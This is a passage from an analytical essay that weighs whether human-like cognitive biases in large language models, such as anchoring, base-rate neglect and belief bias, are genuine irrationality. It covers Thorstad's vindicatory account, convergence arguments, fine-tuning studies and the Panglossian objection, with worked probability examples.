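$$P(\text{paragraph} \mid \text{accountant}) = 0.1 \times 0.50 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.059$$

The sailing accountant is the right answer if the question is which description makes the paragraph less surprising, but not if it is which description is more likely to be true. The model was asked something closer to the second question, so it probably did make a mistake. It changed its answer when it was reminded that everyone who fits the narrower description also fits the broader one. Asking the two questions separately would show whether the model had confused them.

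### What accuser and defender each have to show

Thorstad's most general point in *Cognitive bias in large language models* is that using a piece of information isn't necessarily misusing it. Anyone alleging bias has to show either that the information was irrelevant or that it received too much weight.

Showing excess weight sounds as if it requires knowing the ideal weight *w\**, which researchers seldom do. But they can work backwards from the observed weight to the trust it implies. If the errors in a person's own belief and in the anchor are independent, a weight of *w* is right only when

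$$\frac{\sigma_A}{\sigma_B} = \sqrt{\frac{1 - w}{w}}$$

For the wheel of fortune, *w* was 0.36 and the ratio is 1.33. The participants' estimates would have been reasonable if the wheel's typical error about the United Nations was only a third larger than their own, which is implausible. For ChatGPT's estimates of a bartender's books, *w* was about 0.63 and the ratio is 0.77. Defending those estimates would require arguing that it was reasonable to treat a random number as a better guide than ChatGPT's own guess. ChatGPT had so little information about the bartender that this isn't absurd, but it is still hard to accept.

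A researcher can also test for bias by comparing two answers, without knowing the correct one. A spin of a fair wheel gives no evidence about the percentage of UN members that are African, so a good reasoner would give the same estimate after a 10 as after a 65. Gigerenzer objects to such comparisons when different people give the two answers, because no individual has contradicted themselves. Kahneman and Tversky reply that a drug trial can show that one drug works better than another even though no patient takes both. The objection is even weaker for a language model, because a researcher can give both prompts to the same model with the same parameters. The researcher does have to repeat each prompt many times. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, found that a single model's responses to the same task varied significantly.

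Those who defend a model as rational usually reply that it was reasonable to presume the number mattered. Thorstad argues this for Codex on the grounds that its training text was mostly honest. But a presumption that is reasonable in general may not be reasonable in a particular setting. Defenders have to show that nothing in the prompt was a reason to disregard the number, and that the model relies less on sources that are less reliable.

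Whether it is rational for a model to rely on a number depends partly on who chose it. A programmer has little reason to plant misleading code in their own files, but a seller has a clear reason to open with a high price. If buyers used a model that treated every figure as an honest hint, sellers would soon learn to supply higher figures. A habit that may be sensible in a programmer's files could then cost buyers money.

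Either side's explanations can also be too flexible. Gigerenzer observes that researchers can attribute neglect of base rates to judging by resemblance, and too much reliance on them to anchoring. Defenders can likewise describe a small shift towards a number as caution and a large one as trust in the user. A result is not evidence for an explanation that would have fitted either outcome.

### Defences that rest on human limits

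Many defences of human judgment rest on the claim that people do well given how little they can remember and how long thinking takes. Lieder and colleagues defend anchoring this way, and the philosopher Kevin Dorst makes a series of such arguments on the blog *Stranger Apologies*, including "Representativeness is Rational When Memory is Limited". Under Thorstad's surrogate account, these defences apply to a model only if it has similar limits.

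Memory is often a clear difference between people and models. A model with the list of famous names in its prompt should be compared with a person holding a printed list, who would have little excuse for a wrong answer. A model that has to rely on what it learned in training may have more of an excuse, since it can't search its training data for missing examples.

The effort of thinking is harder to compare, because a model that answers immediately doesn't choose how long to think. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that training may fix this in advance, by keeping shortcuts that work well within limited computation along with cues for when to use them. They call this instrumental use. The alternative is mimetic absorption, in which a model picks up shortcuts from human text and uses them whether or not they save computation. In a guessing game that required repeated steps of reasoning, their model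 calculated exhaustively when it could and used simple rules when the problem required too much computation. This looks instrumental, but the model's errors on the Linda-style problems looked more like absorption.

Reasoning models can take more steps, but the user pays for them. Suppose another 1,000 tokens cost one cent and the user is pricing 10,000 shirts. A mistake of a dollar per shirt would cost $10,000, so the extra tokens are worth buying if they lower the chance of that mistake by just one in a million. A model that stopped early would therefore be unlikely to save its user money.

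Thorstad suggests that modern models have enough computing power for complicated probabilistic calculations, which makes a Bayesian defence more believable for them than for people. But the more computing power a model has, the harder it is to argue that it needed a shortcut, so a defender can use only one of these arguments on a given task.

Models may also differ from people in purpose, as a reader argued in a comment on Dorst's essay *ChatGPT challenges the case for human irrationality* (2023). If the training text contains "cats are fluffy" 1,000 times and "cats are sleek" 2,000 times, an unbiased predictor should continue "cats are" with "sleek" twice as often as with "fluffy". By that standard, a model that accurately reproduces people's mistaken estimates is unbiased, though a user who wants to know how long a river is would consider it biased. The user's standard seems right for a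 chatbot sold as an assistant, but much less obviously right for a pretrained model that has only learned to continue text.

In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think* (2024), Stoljar and Zhang argue that thinkers are by nature rational, that ChatGPT does not count as rational because it doesn't respond correctly to its evidence, and that it is therefore not a thinker. If they are right, enough evidence of a model's irrationality would show that it isn't a thinker at all, and so isn't the kind of thing that can be irrational. This doesn't undermine the surrogate account, because that account doesn't require models to be thinkers.

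### The argument from convergence

Thorstad uses an argument from Dasgupta and colleagues to reason in the other direction, from models to people. It would be surprising if two very different systems made the same mistake, but not if both found the same good answer. So when a model shows a human "bias", this is some evidence that the pattern is rational.

Dorst makes the argument using GPT-4. Asked which of two American cities was larger, GPT-4 was 73 percent confident on average but right only 53 percent of the time. When it imagined coin flips, it switched between heads and tails 60.8 percent of the time, much as people do, whereas a real coin would switch half the time. Dorst also described to GPT-4 a series of draws, ten red marbles and ten green, from a bag that was either mostly red or mostly green. GPT-4 ended up 61.5 percent confident that the bag was mostly red when the early draws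 favoured red, and 35 percent confident when they favoured green.

Dorst's cautious conclusion from this is that a fundamentally probabilistic system can make these errors, so they don't prove that people reason in some other way. Dorst also draws the radical conclusion that the errors may be signs of rationality.

Even the cautious conclusion is open to doubt, because GPT-4 could assign probabilities to tokens without having a sound method for calculating the probability that a bag is mostly red. The city result is also weak evidence for any conclusion, because Dorst deliberately chose cities of similar size, and hard questions make almost anyone look overconfident. The marble result counts against the radical conclusion. The order of the draws carries no information about the bag, so at least one of the two answers must be wrong.

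The main objection is that models learn from human text. The two systems aren't independent, and agreement between a witness and someone who has read the witness's statement proves little. Suppose that a human pattern is equally likely to have a rational cause or to be a mistake, and that a model would show it 80 percent of the time if the cause was rational. If an independent system would share a mere mistake 20 percent of the time, then seeing the pattern raises the probability of a rational cause to

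$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.80$$

If a model trained on human text would copy the mistake 70 percent of the time, the result is only

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.7} \approx 0.53$$

Dorst replies that a mere copy of human text would be about as clever as the average internet user, whereas GPT-4 does far better on difficult exams. It must also have read plenty of explanations of the Linda problem, so why would it learn the right answers to a law exam but not to this problem? Mukherjee and Chang's results suggest an answer, since their model had apparently learned the published solution without learning to apply the rule elsewhere. It never made the error on close variants of the Linda problem, but made it in 73 percent of trials on one set of unfamiliar problems and 96 percent on another.

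### Where in training the patterns arise

If models copy human biases, the choice of human text they learn from should matter. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with versions that developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, in some cases also using people's ratings. Its tests included belief bias and the certainty effect, in which people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the strongest possible bias in the human direction.

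| Model family | Certainty effect, pretrained | Certainty effect, fine-tuned | Belief bias on invalid arguments, pretrained | Belief bias on invalid arguments, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| T5 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

A low bias score can mean that a model hasn't understood the task well enough to be biased. A model that always picks the last option, whatever the options are, scores 0, and the pretrained GPT-3 did almost exactly this in another of the tests. The pretrained Mistral's low score made it seem that fine-tuning had created most of the bias, but the tendency was already there. When the researchers showed the pretrained model a few unrelated questions and answers to teach it the format, its certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the fine-tuned version's.

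A later experiment supports this. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, using three random seeds for each combination. They measured 32 biases, most of them with Malberg and colleagues' battery. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, but the grouping was loose. On a measure of clustering that runs from −1 to 1, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. The two base models also differ in size and design, so "pretraining" here includes those differences as well as the training text.

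These results favour the objection to the convergence argument, since most of what a model learns in pretraining comes from people. They don't prove that the patterns are mistakes, because a model could learn good habits from human text too. Differences between models weaken the claim that rational pressures push all capable systems the same way, which the convergence argument depends on. After their original fine-tuning, T5 had a belief bias of 0.50 on valid arguments and OLMo had −0.32, and most of the retrained versions kept the sign of their base model. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also found that models' mistakes often differ from human ones.

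A better test would use a model trained on no human-written text. Researchers could train a small one on generated records in which numbers of known reliability precede the quantities they are meant to indicate. If that model still gave unreliable numbers too much weight, the cause could not be imitation of people.

Similar behaviour can have different causes. In 2025, Steven Lehr and colleagues reported that GPT-4o's opinion of Vladimir Putin shifted after it wrote an essay for or against him, and shifted more if it had supposedly chosen which essay to write. People do something similar, and psychologists usually attribute it to the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs. Critics said the result came from the text in the model's context window. Lehr and colleagues reject this in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), and Lehr told the Harvard Gazette that context alone can't explain why choosing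 made such a difference. But perhaps it can, because someone who chooses to praise Putin probably likes him more than someone who has to. A model that continues in the voice of the essay's author should therefore express a warmer opinion of him if the author chose to write the praise, even without any conflict between the model's beliefs and actions.

### Bias against accuracy, speed and robustness

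A bias score measures only one of several things users care about. Thorstad lists accuracy, speed, efficiency and resilience to changes in the environment, and notes that improving one often makes another worse. A pull towards an anchor can be an improvement if it reduces variance enough to outweigh the bias it adds.

Suppose that shops in a chain sell 100 coats a week on average. The manager of a new shop wants to estimate its long-run weekly sales and has one week of figures, which typically differ from the long-run average by 40 coats. The manager could simply use the first week's figure, or go halfway from there to 100. If the shop's true average is *θ*, the chain's average is *A* and the weight on it is *w*, then

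$$\text{expected squared error} = w^2 (A - \theta)^2 + (1 - w)^2 \times 40^2$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The square root of the total gives the typical error:

| Shop's true average | Typical error, first week only | Typical error, halfway to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 20 |
| 120 | 40 | 22 |
| 160 | 40 | 36 |
| 200 | 40 | 54 |

The halfway rule is statistically biased for every shop except an exactly average one, but its typical error is smaller unless the shop is more than about 69 coats from the chain's average. If shops' true averages vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 40, a weight of one half is exactly *w\**, and the typical error across all shops falls from 40 to 28. A critic who saw only the 200-coat shop would conclude that the manager had anchored on an irrelevant number.

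Accuracy can also make bad reasoning look good. The "random" numbers in Jhang's experiment were always the true value multiplied or divided by 1.5. For a shop that really sells 120 coats, they would be 180 and 80, and a manager whose own estimate was far off would reduce the error by moving halfway to either number. A badly informed model would therefore have been more accurate if it trusted a number that the prompt called random. It would still have reasoned badly, because it had no way of knowing that the number was close to the truth.

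In practice, strong performance and measurable bias often go together. *Large language artificial intelligence models clinical reasoning frontier* (*NEJM Clinician*, 2024) reports that GPT-4 on its own outperformed physicians on six complex cases, but that such models are prone to the same biases as people. Itzhak and colleagues found that belief bias rose along with accuracy at logic in the GPT-3 family. Part of this rise is expected when a model stops guessing. GPT-4, however, was both more accurate (84 percent) and less biased than the later GPT-3 models. Reducing one bias can also worsen another. In Knipper and colleagues' tests, more detailed prompts reduced most biases by up to 14.9 percent but increased overattribution by up to 8.8 percent.

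Thorstad concludes that researchers should test models in the settings where people will use them, instead of looking for artificial settings where they fail. This is good advice for someone deciding whether to buy a model, but artificial tests remain the best way to find out why a model fails, because they are the only place where a researcher can ensure that a number carries no information about the answer. A hospital that sees a model follow a colleague's wrong diagnosis can't tell from that case alone whether the model gave too much weight to the colleague's opinion or had little other evidence.

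### The Panglossian objection

Someone determined to defend every judgment can usually find a task, standard or environment that makes it look sensible. Kahneman complained in 1981 that critics who do this recognise only two kinds of error, "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West called the attitude Panglossian, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that we live in the best of all possible worlds.

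Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, also proposed a way to test whether experimenters are using the wrong standard. If they were, there would be no obvious reason for more able people to meet that standard more often, but on many tasks they do. *What intelligence tests miss*, an article from the British Psychological Society, puts the correlations with intelligence at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. Errors on different tasks also tend to be correlated, as Hitchcock (2000) explains in a review of Stanovich's book *Who Is Rational?*, so they can't all be random slips.

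The correlations are modest, and a defender can say that clever people are simply better at guessing what an examiner wants. That objection is stronger for language models, which were trained on the examiners' textbooks. Still, applying the same test to models supports the view that slot-machine numbers deserve no weight, since larger models mostly follow them less. The results are less clear across biases in general. Knipper and colleagues found that models with more than 32 billion parameters were less biased in only 39.5 percent of cases.

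Thorstad rejects the Panglossian label. The 2023 version of his paper was subtitled "Cautious optimism meets anti-Panglossian meliorism", and in it he accepted that framing effects in models are real and undesirable. In the later version, subtitled "A vindicatory approach", he lists framing among several further allegations that he leaves to future research, and warns that the same defences may not work for all of them. He also cites philosophers who have challenged the standards behind framing effects in people. This position may be more careful, but the paper no longer names any bias that he accepts in a language model. His acceptance of framing effects was the best evidence that he would recognise such a bias.

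There seems to be no published reply to Thorstad's paper yet, so the objections to it come mostly from the older debate about human rationality. A defender of the paper could answer them by saying in advance which result would count as a bias. A good candidate is an estimate that moves a third of the way towards a random number, even though the model generated the number itself and described it as irrelevant.
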